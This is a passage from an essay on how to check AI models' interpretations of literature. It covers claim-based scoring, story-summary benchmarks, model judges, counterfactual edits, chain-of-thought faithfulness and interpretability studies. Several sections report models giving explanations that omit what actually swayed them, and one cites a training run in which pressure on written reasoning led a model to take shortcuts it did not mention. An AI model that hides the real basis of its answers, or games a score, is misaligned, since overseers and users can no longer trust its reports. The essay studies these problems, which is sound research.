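| 1 | He reaches a fork in an autumn wood | "diverged in a yellow wood" | Supported |
| 2 | He is sorry that he can't take both roads | "sorry I could not travel both" | Supported |
| 3 | He looks down one and takes the other | "looked down one", "took the other" | Supported |
| 4 | The road he takes is grassy | "it was grassy" | Supported |
| 5 | Far fewer people have used it | "really about the same" | Contradicted |
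| 6 | He doubts that he will ever come back | "doubted if I should ever come back" | Supported |
| 7 | He will say that it made all the difference | "I shall be telling this" | Supported |
| 8 | His life will be better for it | "all the difference" | Undetermined |

Six of the eight claims are supported, so the answer scores a respectable 75% even though its interpretation is bad. Claims 5 and 8 make this the popular reading. The other six describe the plot, and someone who thinks the poem is about self-deception would accept all of them. Adding four more correct plot details would have raised the score to 10 out of 12, or 83%, without improving the interpretation.

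A program could easily raise the score to 88%. Many programs carry out the second step by looking for lines that resemble the claim, and the line that most resembles claim 5 is "I took the one less traveled by". A program that looked only at that line would mark the claim as supported, even though the middle of the poem conflicts with the line.

Removing the two bad claims would raise the score to 100%. But a reader who learns only that a man took a grassy road, and that he will say it made all the difference, will probably still come away with the popular reading. The answer never mentions that the roads were equally worn, and the score ignores omissions, a limit that Min and colleagues acknowledge. A model can therefore raise its score by saying less. Anyone checking an interpretation should also look for the lines that count most against it and see whether the interpretation accounts for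 them.

### Tests on novels and stories

In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) applied the method to summaries of 26 novels. They chose novels published in 2023 or 2024, so that models were unlikely to have seen any commentary on them, and hired 14 people who had already read them. GPT-4 split five models' summaries into 3,158 claims. The readers marked each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify. They marked 91% of Claude 3 Opus's claims as faithful, and between 69% and 78% for each of the other four models.

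Models did much worse when they had to check the claims in place of the readers. The best automatic checker, Claude 3 Opus with the whole novel in its prompt, had an F1 score of only 58.2 out of 100 for finding unfaithful claims. Checkers did even worse when they were given only the quotations that readers had picked as evidence. That makes sense, because about half of the unfaithful claims took indirect reasoning to refute. For example, one summary said that the character Juniper Song felt admiration, among other feelings, when she met the writer Athena Liu. The reader rejected this because Juniper doesn't admire Athena anywhere in the novel, and no single quotation could prove that.

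In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) used 32 amateur stories, each short enough for a person to check completely. In one, a man asks a woman to be his valentine, she agrees, and he says "Her heart was mine". By the end, he has cut out her heart to eat it. A summary described him as dreaming of finding love. The early lines support that description but the ending shows it is wrong, so a checker that looks only at the lines most similar to the summary would miss the mistake.

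None of the automatic checkers in this study scored above 70% on balanced accuracy, the average of a checker's accuracy on faithful summaries and its accuracy on unfaithful ones. Guessing would score 50%. The checkers also disagreed widely, with one accepting 18% of the summaries and another accepting 97%.

Some newer tests guard against checkers that accept nearly everything. *CLIPPER* (2025), a method for generating claims about 479 novels, pairs each true claim with a false one that differs only in a small detail. A model gets credit only if it judges both correctly. A model that accepts every claim would score zero, and one that guesses would score 25%.

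Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) report some of the most recent scores on fiction in *ClueWeaver*, which tested fairly small and cheap models on NoCha, a set of true and false claims about novels. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged 64.9% of the claims correctly and GPT-5 nano 60.4%, while guessing would score about 50%. Their own system, also called ClueWeaver, scored 61.3%. One part finds relevant paragraphs, and another judges the claim from them and cites their numbers so that readers can look them up. The small Qwen model that ClueWeaver builds on scored 49.5% by itself, but it was given only as much of each novel's beginning as fit in its context window. Zhu and colleagues didn't test the largest models of 2026, which may well do much better.

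All of these tests concern summaries or statements about a plot, so they are indirect evidence about interpretations. They probably make claim checking look easier than it is for a poem, because plot is the easiest part of a text to check.

### Irony, tone and claims about the whole text

Entailment works well for checking claims about plot and paraphrases. *VeriTrail* (2025), which tested a checker on new versions of the FABLES summaries, gives a typical example from a novel in which villagers and a prosecutor believe that Altha Weyward used her powers to make John Milburn's cows trample him to death. No interpretation is needed to see that if this is true, the claim that Altha stands accused of his murder must also be true.

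Other claims must be true even though no line states them. *Entailed Between the Lines* (Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues, 2025) calls these implied entailments. When someone invites Sophie to a party and she replies "I am too tired", the text states that she claims to be tired and implies that she would rather not go. The researchers trained an older language model on each of four existing entailment datasets and tested it on everyday situations like this one. It recognized 90–98% of the explicit claims but only 50–71% of the implied ones. The model could tell the two kinds apart 97.3% of the time after training on the researchers' own examples, so the older training data were probably part of the problem.

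A claim about irony usually goes beyond what a text entails, even by implication. For example, Frost's poem gives good evidence that its speaker is deceiving himself, but doesn't entail it, because he may know that the roads were alike and be planning the story as a joke. That claim is therefore undetermined, but so is the claim that the speaker is a farmer, for which the poem contains no evidence. A score that treats these two claims alike penalizes a model for interpreting the poem.

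Claims about tone and style are also hard to check because the evidence may be spread across the whole text. One of the FABLES readers could tell immediately whether a book "grapples with the scars of colonialism", but had trouble finding a quotation to prove it. Another told Kim and colleagues that the accurate citation for a claim about writing style would be the whole book. Similarly, the claim that Frost's speaker keeps taking back what he says rests on a pattern across several lines, which a checker will miss if it looks at them one at a time.

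Researchers have often avoided the problem of checking interpretive claims by leaving them out. In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah and colleagues told the people checking summaries to ignore commentary on a story's themes. That was reasonable for a study of summaries, but it excludes most of what a reader would want to check in an interpretation.

### A label for what the text permits

One fix is to add a fourth label, "permitted by the text", for a claim that the text gives some reason to believe and does not contradict, but that a careful reader need not accept. The claim about self-deception would be permitted, while the claim that the speaker is a farmer would remain undetermined. Claim 8 is a borderline case. People usually say that something "made all the difference" when it turned out well, which is some reason to think that the speaker's life was better, but the sigh makes this doubtful.

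No one seems to have published a test that applies exactly this scheme to interpretations of poems or songs. The closest is *Is the Top Still Spinning?* (Subbiah, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which used the STORYSUMM stories. The title refers to the film *Inception*, which ends before showing whether a spinning top falls. A summary that says the top is about to fall is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong, so the researchers proposed four labels: supported, unsupported, ambiguous and not applicable.

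Their "ambiguous" label resembles "permitted", but most of the ambiguity they found came from the summaries' wording. A summary might use a word with a slightly different meaning, assume a minor detail or skip a cause. The rarest kind, in which a summary states outright something the author left open, is the closest to literary interpretation. The researchers labeled general comments on a story's meaning, such as that it is about love overcoming obstacles, "not applicable" and mostly set them aside.

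They also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite ambiguous claims to stay closer to the story. All three human readers agreed on 36% of the original claims and 57% of the rewritten ones. Similar rewriting would help with Frost. "He took the less traveled road" could become "He expects to say that he took the less traveled road", which is true.

But rewriting can also remove the interpretation. In one story, strange figures take a man away. A summary calls them aliens, a word the story never uses, and the rewritten summary avoids it. The rewrite is safer as a summary, but it leaves out an interpretation that someone asking what the story meant would want to hear.

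*Reading Too Much Into It?* (2026) includes a set of grading instructions that is even closer in spirit. A grader labels an explanation of someone's behaviour as plausible, implausible or unclear, and a lack of support alone need not make it implausible. However, the scenarios come from everyday life, and a story contains far more text that an explanation could contradict.

Researchers have no agreed label for permitted claims, so some accept claims that others reject. *Averaging Bias* (2026) instructs a model judge to reject unsupported inferences and any case it is unsure about. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) instructs a model judge of novel summaries to accept reasonable conclusions and clearly implied information. The claim that Frost's speaker is deceiving himself would probably fail under the first set of instructions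 and could pass under the second. The same interpretations could therefore receive very different scores depending on the instructions.

The fourth label would carry its own risk, because vague claims are easy to permit. For example, nothing in Frost's poem contradicts the claim that it explores the human condition. Graders could limit this risk by citing the lines that favour a permitted claim and the strongest line against it, and by reporting permitted claims separately from supported ones.

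### Models as judges

Human graders are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use a model as the judge, often to grade a whole interpretation at once. *Poller* (Wang, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on GPT-4 Turbo's interpretations of 40 unpublished Chinese poems. The five poets had scored these interpretations from 0 to 100 under eight headings, and four models scored them by the same rules. The poets' averages match those for the 40 more typical poems in *Can ChatGPT Really Understand Modern Chinese Poetry?*, so these are probably the same ratings, not an independent set.

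The last column below shows the average gap when each model played the role of the poet. The researchers gave the model the poet's background, views on poetry and reviews, and told it to state its role before scoring.

| Judge | Average score | Gap from the poets | Gap when playing the poet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five poets | 79.1 | | |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.5 | 14.4 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.7 | 12.6 | 6.7 |
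| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.1 | 11.0 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Turbo | 87.7 | 8.6 | 6.6 |

When not given the role, every model gave higher scores than the poets did under every heading. GPT-4 Turbo gave the highest, perhaps because it was grading its own work. The other three also gave inflated scores, so self-preference can't fully explain the inflation. All four models are now old, and newer ones may grade more strictly.

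Role-playing roughly halved the gap between the average scores given by three of the models and those given by the poets. This is weaker evidence of good judgement than it appears, because Wang and colleagues compared averages, not scores for individual poems. If the poets score two interpretations 60 and 98 and a model scores them 98 and 60, both averages are 79 and the gap is zero, although the model is badly wrong about both. A model that took ten points off every score would also have come closer to the poets. The wording of the prompt mattered too. When Qwen2.5-Turbo played the poet without first stating its role, its gap grew from 8.6 to 13.6.

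*The LALA Benchmark* reports results that seem much more favourable to model judges. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the 17 models almost exactly as the human experts did, with a rank correlation of 0.988, where 1 means identical rankings. It agreed with the experts about which model was better in 132 of the 136 possible pairs. But the experts graded the models' answers to the original questions, while Sol graded their answers to reworded versions.

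Agreement on rankings also doesn't show agreement on single answers, because averaging hides mistakes. Suppose a judge's grades, on LALA's scale from 0 to 2, typically differ from an expert's by 0.6 of a point, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Over the 222 questions in this comparison, most of these errors cancel out. The typical error in a model's average is 0.6 divided by the square root of 222, which is 0.04 of a point, or 2% of the full mark. The models' averages ran from about 3% to 72%, so an error of that size would hardly affect their order. A judge that is equally strict with every model doesn't change the order either. Sol's average grade was about six percentage points lower than the experts'.

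The scores for single questions agreed much less well, with a correlation of 0.619. In about a fifth of the comparisons, Sol's average grade differed from the expert's by at least one point out of two. Some of this disagreement must come from Sol and the experts grading different answers. The study didn't measure how often they would give the same answer the same grade, which readers need to know before relying on a single grade.

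Two model judges, Sol and the much smaller Qwen3 14B, graded the same answers. They gave the same grade 66.5% of the time, including failed answers that automatically got zero. When they differed, Qwen usually gave the higher grade. It also ranked one model second that both Sol and the experts placed eleventh.

One disagreement between the judges Qwen and Sol was about a joke. Rob, who is wearing a bright blue shirt, gives Jane a gardener's phone number from memory. She asks where he got "this number", and he says he picked it up in a vintage shop. The joke is that "number" can also mean an eye-catching piece of clothing. GPT-OSS 120B instead generated an explanation in which Rob had bought a vinyl record and given Jane the track number of a song about a gardener. Qwen gave this full marks for explaining a double meaning, and Sol gave it zero. The question mentions no record or song, so a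 judge that split the explanation into claims and looked for each one in the text should have caught the invention.

### When human readers disagree

All these comparisons use human grades as the standard, but people also disagree, and more about stories than about biographies. When two people checked the same facts for Min and colleagues, they agreed 88–96% of the time. For *STORYSUMM*, three of the researchers labelled whole summaries as faithful or unfaithful, and at first all three agreed on only 46% of them. Random guessing would have produced agreement on about a quarter. The 46% isn't directly comparable with the 88–96%, because one overlooked detail can change the label of a whole summary.

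Much of this disagreement came from missed details. The three researchers settled every case by discussion, and Subbiah and colleagues describe many errors as obvious once someone points them out. The results also depended heavily on how carefully people read. Workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk accepted 97% of the summaries, freelancers from another site accepted 64%, and the researchers accepted 45%.

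Agreement among checkers doesn't guarantee accuracy, either. Three freelancers who checked the summaries sentence by sentence agreed almost perfectly, and found 35 of the 96 unfaithful. When the researchers added errors that other readers had caught, the number of unfaithful summaries rose to 60.

Readers who had a list of possible mistakes suggested by GPT-4 found some of those extra errors. They caught errors that everyone else had missed, but they also accepted some suggestions that were wrong. In one story, Margaret Scott curses the narrator's father, and the narrator suffers for it. The summary called the narrator a victim of the curse. GPT-4 listed this as a possible error, and the readers agreed because the father was the target. The summary was correct, since the narrator says that Margaret "cursed me to this life".

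Other disagreements remain after careful reading. In *Is the Top Still Spinning?*, Subbiah and colleagues found that readers often had legitimate reasons for opposite labels. Three readers agreed on 76% of the sentences in summaries written by people and 73% of those in summaries written by models. This difference is not statistically significant, so bad writing by models doesn't explain the disagreements.

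Graders could distinguish missed evidence from real disagreement by first labelling each claim on their own, then sharing their evidence and labelling it again. A reader who had accepted that Frost's speaker took a much less used road would probably change the label after seeing that the roads were worn "really about the same". If two readers looked at the same lines and still disagreed about whether the speaker is deceiving himself, that would be a good reason to label the claim permitted. Requiring them to settle on one answer, as STORYSUMM did, would lose that information.

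## Testing stated reasons by editing the text

A model that cites the equally worn roads in Frost's "The Road Not Taken" may have relied on those lines, or it may only be repeating commentary that cites them. A counterfactual edit can help show which. This is a small change to the text that tests whether the interpretation changes as the stated reasons imply. If a line led the model to a reading, reversing the line's meaning should make that reading less common. Changing a line the model did not mention should make little difference.

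### Editing "really about the same"

Suppose a model says that "The Road Not Taken" is about self-deception because passersby had worn the two roads "really about the same". The obvious edit replaces "about" with "not" and the "Though" that introduces the remark with "And". The grassy road is now less worn, so the speaker will be telling the truth when he says he took "the one less traveled by".

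But the next stanza makes the same point, where both roads "equally lay" under fresh leaves. A model that lost the first piece of evidence could still reach the same reading from the second. The tester therefore needs a second edit, such as changing "And both that morning equally lay" to "And mine alone that morning lay". Both edits keep the rhymes, so the poem doesn't look damaged.

As with the title-only control, one answer per version isn't enough, so the tester could ask the same question 50 times per version, each time in a new conversation. Someone who doesn't know which version produced each answer would then mark whether it says the speaker's later story will be untrue. The tester could then calculate the share of answers that say this for each version.

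The test also needs control edits, since models sometimes change their answers after trivial changes in wording. One control alters a detail the model didn't cite, such as changing "yellow wood" to "russet wood". Another rewords the cited line but keeps its meaning, for example by describing the roads as "very nearly the same". If the model then gave the same reading less often, it would be sensitive to the line's wording and not only to its meaning.

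The effect of the cited line is the drop in the rate after the reversal, minus the drop after a control edit. If the rates are p₀ for the original, p₁ for the reversed version and p₂ for the control, the effect is (p₀ − p₁) − (p₀ − p₂) = p₂ − p₁, so the right comparison is between the two edited versions.

### A new poem as a control for memory

Frost's poem is too famous for this test to be conclusive by itself. If the model still gives the self-deception reading after both edits, its stated reason may have been false, and the title alone may have triggered the reading. But the stated reason may also have been true, with the model taking the equal wear of the roads from a memorized version of the poem instead of the altered one in the prompt.

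The tester can rule out the second possibility by using a new poem with the same structure, because the model can't have memorized the poem or any commentary on it. In the new poem, a woman picks one of two keys, which the poem twice describes as equally rusty, and imagines telling her grandchildren that she chose the rusty one. The tester can make the same kinds of edits to this poem.

This table uses invented numbers to show how the results might look. Each is the number of answers, out of 50, that say the speaker's later story will be untrue.

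| Version | Frost's poem | New poem |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 45 | 40 |
| Uncited detail changed | 44 | 39 |
| Cited line reworded, same meaning | 45 | 38 |
| Cited line reversed | 44 | 27 |
| Both pieces of evidence reversed | 41 | 6 |

For the new poem, the rate is 78% after the change to an uncited detail and 12% after both reversals, a difference of 66 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much such a difference typically varies by chance, is √(0.78 × 0.22/50 + 0.12 × 0.88/50), or about 7 points, so the difference is far too large to be due to chance. For Frost's poem, the difference is only 6 points, also with a standard error of about 7, so there may be no effect. With ten answers per version instead of 50, the standard errors would more than double.

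These results would show that the model can base a reading on such lines, but that its reading of Frost doesn't depend on the prompt containing them. The second edit matters because reversing only the cited line in the new poem leaves 27 answers with the old reading. A tester who stopped there would underestimate how much the model used the evidence.

Some answers may point out that the edited text differs from Frost's and then interpret the standard version. That is a sensible response to someone who seems to have miscopied the poem, so the tester should count those answers separately.

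If a reading disappears when the line the model cited for it is edited, that line mattered, but the explanation may still be incomplete. The model may have relied just as much on something it didn't mention, such as the poet's name or a remark in the user's question. Testing for that requires editing what the explanation leaves out.

### Hints that models don't mention

Most tests for influences that models don't mention have used exam questions. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert, and found that the cues changed models' answers without appearing in their written reasoning. Lanham, Chen and colleagues edited the written reasoning itself in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). Anthropic's 2025 study used six kinds of hint and measured how often models acknowledged a hint that had changed their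 answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%.

Training can make the problem worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which pressure on the written reasoning reduced discussion of shortcuts by 61%, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

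Ordinary users often hint at an answer in their questions. If someone writes "I think this poem is about courage, what do you think?", the model may agree and then find lines to support that reading. Young found that models acknowledged hints that invite this kind of agreement 53.9% of the time. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgment, though final answers are also usually shorter and leave out many things. In either case, a reader who sees only the answer will often not learn that the hint had an effect.

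*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. One of its tests takes cases that failed the hint test, replaces the reasoning with three dots, and counts the reasoning as faithful if the answer changes. A changed answer is good evidence that the reasoning had an effect, but it doesn't show that the reasoning was complete. If a model reads a poem as a celebration of courage partly because the user said so, an explanation that cites only the poem is misleading, even if every line it cites also influenced the reading.

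Editing the written reasoning, rather than the poem, tests whether the reasoning affects the interpretation at all. Lanham and colleagues cut off a model's reasoning at different points and asked for an answer immediately. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions and more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. They also inserted mistakes into the reasoning and let the model continue from there, with similar results.

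A tester could do the same with a poem by inserting the sentence "The second road was plainly less worn" into the reasoning and seeing whether the final interpretation changes. The result probably depends on how much the model needs the reasoning. Without reasoning, Lanham and colleagues' model got 82–96% of the science questions right, but only 28% of the algebra problems. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also argues that a task's difficulty affects the causal role of written reasoning. A model can easily produce the standard reading of a famous poem, so its reasoning may have little effect there. The reasoning may have more effect when the poem is obscure and, like the algebra problems, harder for the model.

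Lanham and colleagues add that reasoning a model writes after its answer is settled can still be accurate. There is less reason to trust it, though, because changing it would not have changed the answer.

### Swapping the labels on Queneau

One of the closest tests on literary prose changes the stated author of a passage. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, used 30 exercises from Barbara Wright's English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote its own version of each exercise. Thirteen models and 556 people then chose which of two versions better matched the style.

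Some judges saw no author labels, some saw correct ones, and some saw swapped ones. The table shows how often they chose GPT-4's version.

| Judges | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| Models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved the models' choices by 34.3 percentage points and people's by 13.7. The models showed the same pattern when the labels said only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's fame doesn't explain it.

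The models also explained their choices, citing features of the passages such as spelling, slang and invented words. If those features had determined the choice, swapping the labels would not have changed it. In a second study with 14 models, Haverals and Martin compared 5,846 pairs of explanations. In each pair, the same model judged the same two passages, once with correct labels and once with swapped labels. The model changed its choice in 32.5% of pairs.

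Haverals and Martin conclude that the label alone was enough to reverse the choice in a third of cases. This is slightly too strong, because a model might sometimes choose differently if asked the same question twice. But random changes can't explain most of the reversals. The share of choices favouring the AI version rose from 39.9% under correct labels to 65.7% under swapped ones, a net shift of about 26 points. Since 32.5% of choices changed in total, about 29% must have moved toward the passage with the human label and about 3% away from it.

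The models' stated reasons reversed along with their choices. One exercise retells the story in Cockney dialect, which Wright conveys with heavy phonetic spelling and GPT-4 mostly with slang. With correct labels, the models chose GPT-4's version 9 times out of 39, and one praised Wright's "extensive phonetic representation". With the labels swapped, they chose it 35 times out of 39, and another model called Wright's version "nearly incomprehensible".

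Either opinion of Wright's Cockney is defensible, so each explanation could pass a check against the text, and only comparing the two reveals the problem. When both explanations in a pair discussed how well the passages followed a formal rule, that argument switched from supporting one passage to supporting the other 30.1% of the time. Arguments about clarity switched 9.0% of the time, perhaps because some of Queneau's exercises are clearly hard to read no matter who wrote them.

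Another exercise is a lipogram, a text that avoids a particular letter, in this case "e". Wright's version never uses the letter, while GPT-4's uses it nine times. The models chose GPT-4's faulty version 28.9% of the time under correct labels and 63.9% of the time when it was labeled as human-written. GPT-4o Mini defended this version for "effectively omitting the letter 'e' throughout the narrative", an explanation that is unfaithful to the text. People, by contrast, chose the faulty version less often when they thought a person had written it, though only 31 to 33 people judged it under each label.

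This experiment tested judgements of style, not meaning, and most of the models are old. The models wrote their explanations after choosing, and Haverals and Martin warn against treating these explanations as showing how the models decided. None of the six types of argument they counted is about the label itself, so the counts don't show how often a model admitted that authorship had influenced it. An explanation that admitted this influence would have been more faithful to the model's reasoning than one that discussed only the prose, even if the judgement was bad.

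The same experiment would be easy to run on interpretations. A tester could ask a model what a new poem means, once with Frost's name under it and once with a student's. The model might cite the same line both times, but describe it as deliberate irony under Frost's name and as a clumsy contradiction under the student's.

### Using explanations to predict answers

Tests with hints and labels are designed to detect unfaithful explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that such tests become less informative as newer models stop being swayed by the hints. Their alternative is to measure how much an explanation helps a reader predict what the model will say about a similar case, since an explanation that describes the model's real criteria should improve those predictions.

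They test this with a second model, the predictor. Suppose the first model reads a patient's details, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. The predictor sees the details and the decision, then reads about another patient who differs in one or two respects and predicts what the first model will decide. It predicts once without the explanation and once with it.

Let A₀ be the predictor's accuracy without explanations and A₁ its accuracy with them. The gain is A₁ − A₀. But the gain alone is a poor measure, because a predictor that is already right 90% of the time can improve by at most 10 points. The largest possible gain is 1 − A₀, which is the predictor's error rate without the explanations. Dividing the actual gain by the largest possible one gives the Normalized Simulatability Gain, or NSG:

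NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

If explanations raise accuracy from 60% to 75%, the NSG is 0.15/0.40, or 0.375. Out of 100 predictions, the explanations have removed 15 of the predictor's 40 errors. An NSG of 1 means they removed every error, and 0 means they didn't help. If they make predictions worse, the NSG is negative, so a fall in accuracy from 60% to 50% gives −0.25.

The measure rewards explanations that help predict whether an edit will change the reading. Suppose a model says of the new poem about the keys that the woman will mislead her grandchildren "because both keys were equally rusty". A predictor can work out that the reading should change if an edit makes her key the rustier one. If the model had instead explained that people romanticize their past, the predictor would have no reason to expect a change. That explanation is plausible and perhaps true, but it doesn't identify which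 words the reading depends on.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Every model's explanations improved the predictors' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, with normalized simulatability gains (NSGs) of 11% to 37%.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It let the car drive on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although its explanation had implied that the victims' sex was irrelevant. The literary equivalent would be an interpretation that changes when someone edits a line the model never mentioned.

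Each model answered each question only once, so some failed predictions may reflect random variation. Mayne and colleagues tested this by asking two models repeatedly. Always predicting the model's most likely answer would have given an NSG of 77.8% for one and 91.0% for the other, but the explanations gave only about 35% for both, so most of the shortfall must have another cause.

None of this evidence is about literature. The cases were rows of a table turned into sentences, and each decision had two options, such as whether an employee would leave or whether a patient had diabetes. The results also varied by subject, from an average NSG of 42.8% for diabetes to 6.0% for moral dilemmas. Interpreting a poem is more like a moral dilemma than a diabetes diagnosis, because people disagree about the answer and about what counts as a reason, so it would be unwise to expect the higher figure for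 poems.

The method would also need changes to work on interpretations. Predicting a free answer is much harder than predicting a yes or no, and Mayne and colleagues call the extension to free text an open problem. A tester could avoid this problem by having the model choose between a few defensible readings, though that loses whatever a free answer would have added. Suitable pairs would also be hard to find. Mayne and colleagues mostly used real records that happened to be similar, but two poems are rarely that similar. Drafts and revised editions of the same poem might work, since they differ by a few words and the poet wrote every version.

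### Can models explain themselves at all?

Sarkar would not call any of these outputs explanations, because his argument assumes that a model can't access the process behind its answers. He proposes the term "exoplanations" to stress that they come from outside the process they are supposed to describe.

Mayne and colleagues tested indirectly whether models have special access to their own criteria. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. If models have no such access, the two explanations should be equally useful for predicting the original model's behaviour. The models' own explanations were slightly more useful in every family, with NSGs 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher, even when the other model was stronger. The advantage also appeared in Google's Gemma 3 models, which don't reason before answering, so it can't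 come only from a model rereading its own reasoning.

This is evidence against the absolute claim in Sarkar's title, but the rest of the result supports him. For GPT-5 models, the outsiders' explanations had an NSG of 31.7%, compared with 35.9% for the models' own. Across the five families, outsiders' explanations provided about 88–95% of the benefit of the models' own. Given the question and the answer, another capable model can apparently work out most of what makes a model's explanation useful. Two models that learned from similar essays about Frost would presumably give similar reasons for the same reading, however each had arrived at it.

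In a July 2026 position paper, Herrewijnen and colleagues accept Sarkar's argument and also argue that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit models' explanations of themselves. They give several reasons to distrust tests based on edits. The same prompt can produce different answers, and removing a comma can change the answer. A model may ignore the text and answer from what it learned in training. Edited text may also look unnatural, which can lead a model to refuse or to respond to the oddness.

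These objections are valid against careless tests, but a careful test can meet most of them. Asking for many answers to each version helps separate the effect of an edit from random variation, and control edits show how much difference a trivial change makes. With the new poem, the model can't rely on knowledge of a particular work, though it can still apply a familiar reading of poems of that kind. Unnatural wording is the hardest to rule out, but a human poet could write the edits, and readers who don't know the original could check that they read naturally.

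Herrewijnen and colleagues criticize this logic but also rely on it when they note that an explanation isn't faithful if it credits certain words but the answer stays the same after those words are removed. That inference can be wrong when a text contains the same evidence twice, as Frost's poem does. When repeated evidence is accounted for, edits are better at exposing a false reason than at proving that a true one is complete. Tools that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, may help with the second task.

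Both papers suggest using models' explanations as arguments for people to evaluate. Sarkar would have a chatbot output a disclaimer that it can't explain its own behaviour, followed by arguments for and against its answer. Such arguments are enough for a reader who only wants to understand a poem, but Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

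Changing the line a model cited and asking for an interpretation in a new conversation is a much better check of its stated reason than asking it to confirm that reason, and takes little more effort. Sarkar recalls the New York lawyers who submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it answered yes. If a model has just cited "really about the same", a reader who asks whether that line led to its interpretation will probably also get a yes.

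## Looking inside the model

If a model still interprets "The Road Not Taken" as a poem about self-deception after someone reverses both lines about the roads, the edits can't show whether the model relied on the title or on a memory of the original lines, because the output looks the same either way. The model's activations might differ between the two cases.

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers can read the activations to find what information they contain. They can also change the activations and see whether the output changes. This second method matters more for checking explanations, because a model's activations can contain information that the model never uses.

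### A rhyme chosen before the line

Much of this work builds on *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. A single artificial neuron is hard to interpret because it usually responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained 30 million features to substitute for part of the model. Features are units that often respond to one recognizable concept, such as Texas. The researchers then drew attribution graphs, which show the features that were active on one prompt and how strongly each promoted other features and the output.

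A graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers tested the graph's predictions on the real model by suppressing some features and adding others. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the real model activated features for Texas and then answered Austin. When the researchers replaced those features with the ones for California, it answered Sacramento.

They used the same method to study how the model writes a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

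When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" instead and also dropped the comparison that begins with "like". Such interventions worked only at the line break. In 25 other poems, the researchers added the features for "rabbit" or "green" at that point, and the line ended with the added word 70% of the time.

This is good evidence that the model had chosen a word in advance and was writing toward it, because the intervention also changed the words leading up to it. It is less clear how common such planning is. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

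### Information that a model doesn't use

Results from other models are mixed. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with public weights. They took the average activations at the end of lines that rhyme on one sound, subtracted the average for another sound, and added the difference to a model's activations as it read a new first line. This changed the rhyme in the second line and often the words leading up to it. With Gemma 2 9B, "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They conclude that such planning is universal, even in models with a billion parameters.

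Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, are more sceptical. They count a model's internal representation of a later word as planning only if it causes the model to write that word and also shapes the words before it. By that standard, the largest of five Qwen-3 models could plan one word ahead. When it completed a sentence about someone who handles financial records, it activated features for "accountant", which led it to write "an" instead of "a". On couplets, the Qwen-3 models often identified a rhyme early but seldom chose the preceding words to lead up to it.

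*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) helps to explain the disagreement. Ma and Rui trained probes, simple classifiers that predict something from a model's activations. In the largest Qwen, Gemma and Llama models they tested, a probe could often predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. The researchers then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, as many as 63% of completions switched to the other rhyme. In the other models, this replacement had almost no effect, but replacing the activations at the last word of the first line worked well.

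So most of these models seem to attend to the earlier word they have to rhyme with, and not use the information at the line break. Maar and colleagues also got consistent effects by changing activations at that earlier word. This is similar to changing the word itself, so it is weaker evidence of a plan than an effect at the line break would be.

The same problem would arise with an interpretation. Even if a probe could detect in a model's activations that the two roads in Frost's "The Road Not Taken" were equally worn, the model might still have based its interpretation on something else.

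### Adding 36 and 59

The best-known mismatch between a model's stated reasons and its activations comes from arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. The attribution graph showed two parallel calculations. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5, which combined with the estimate gives 95.

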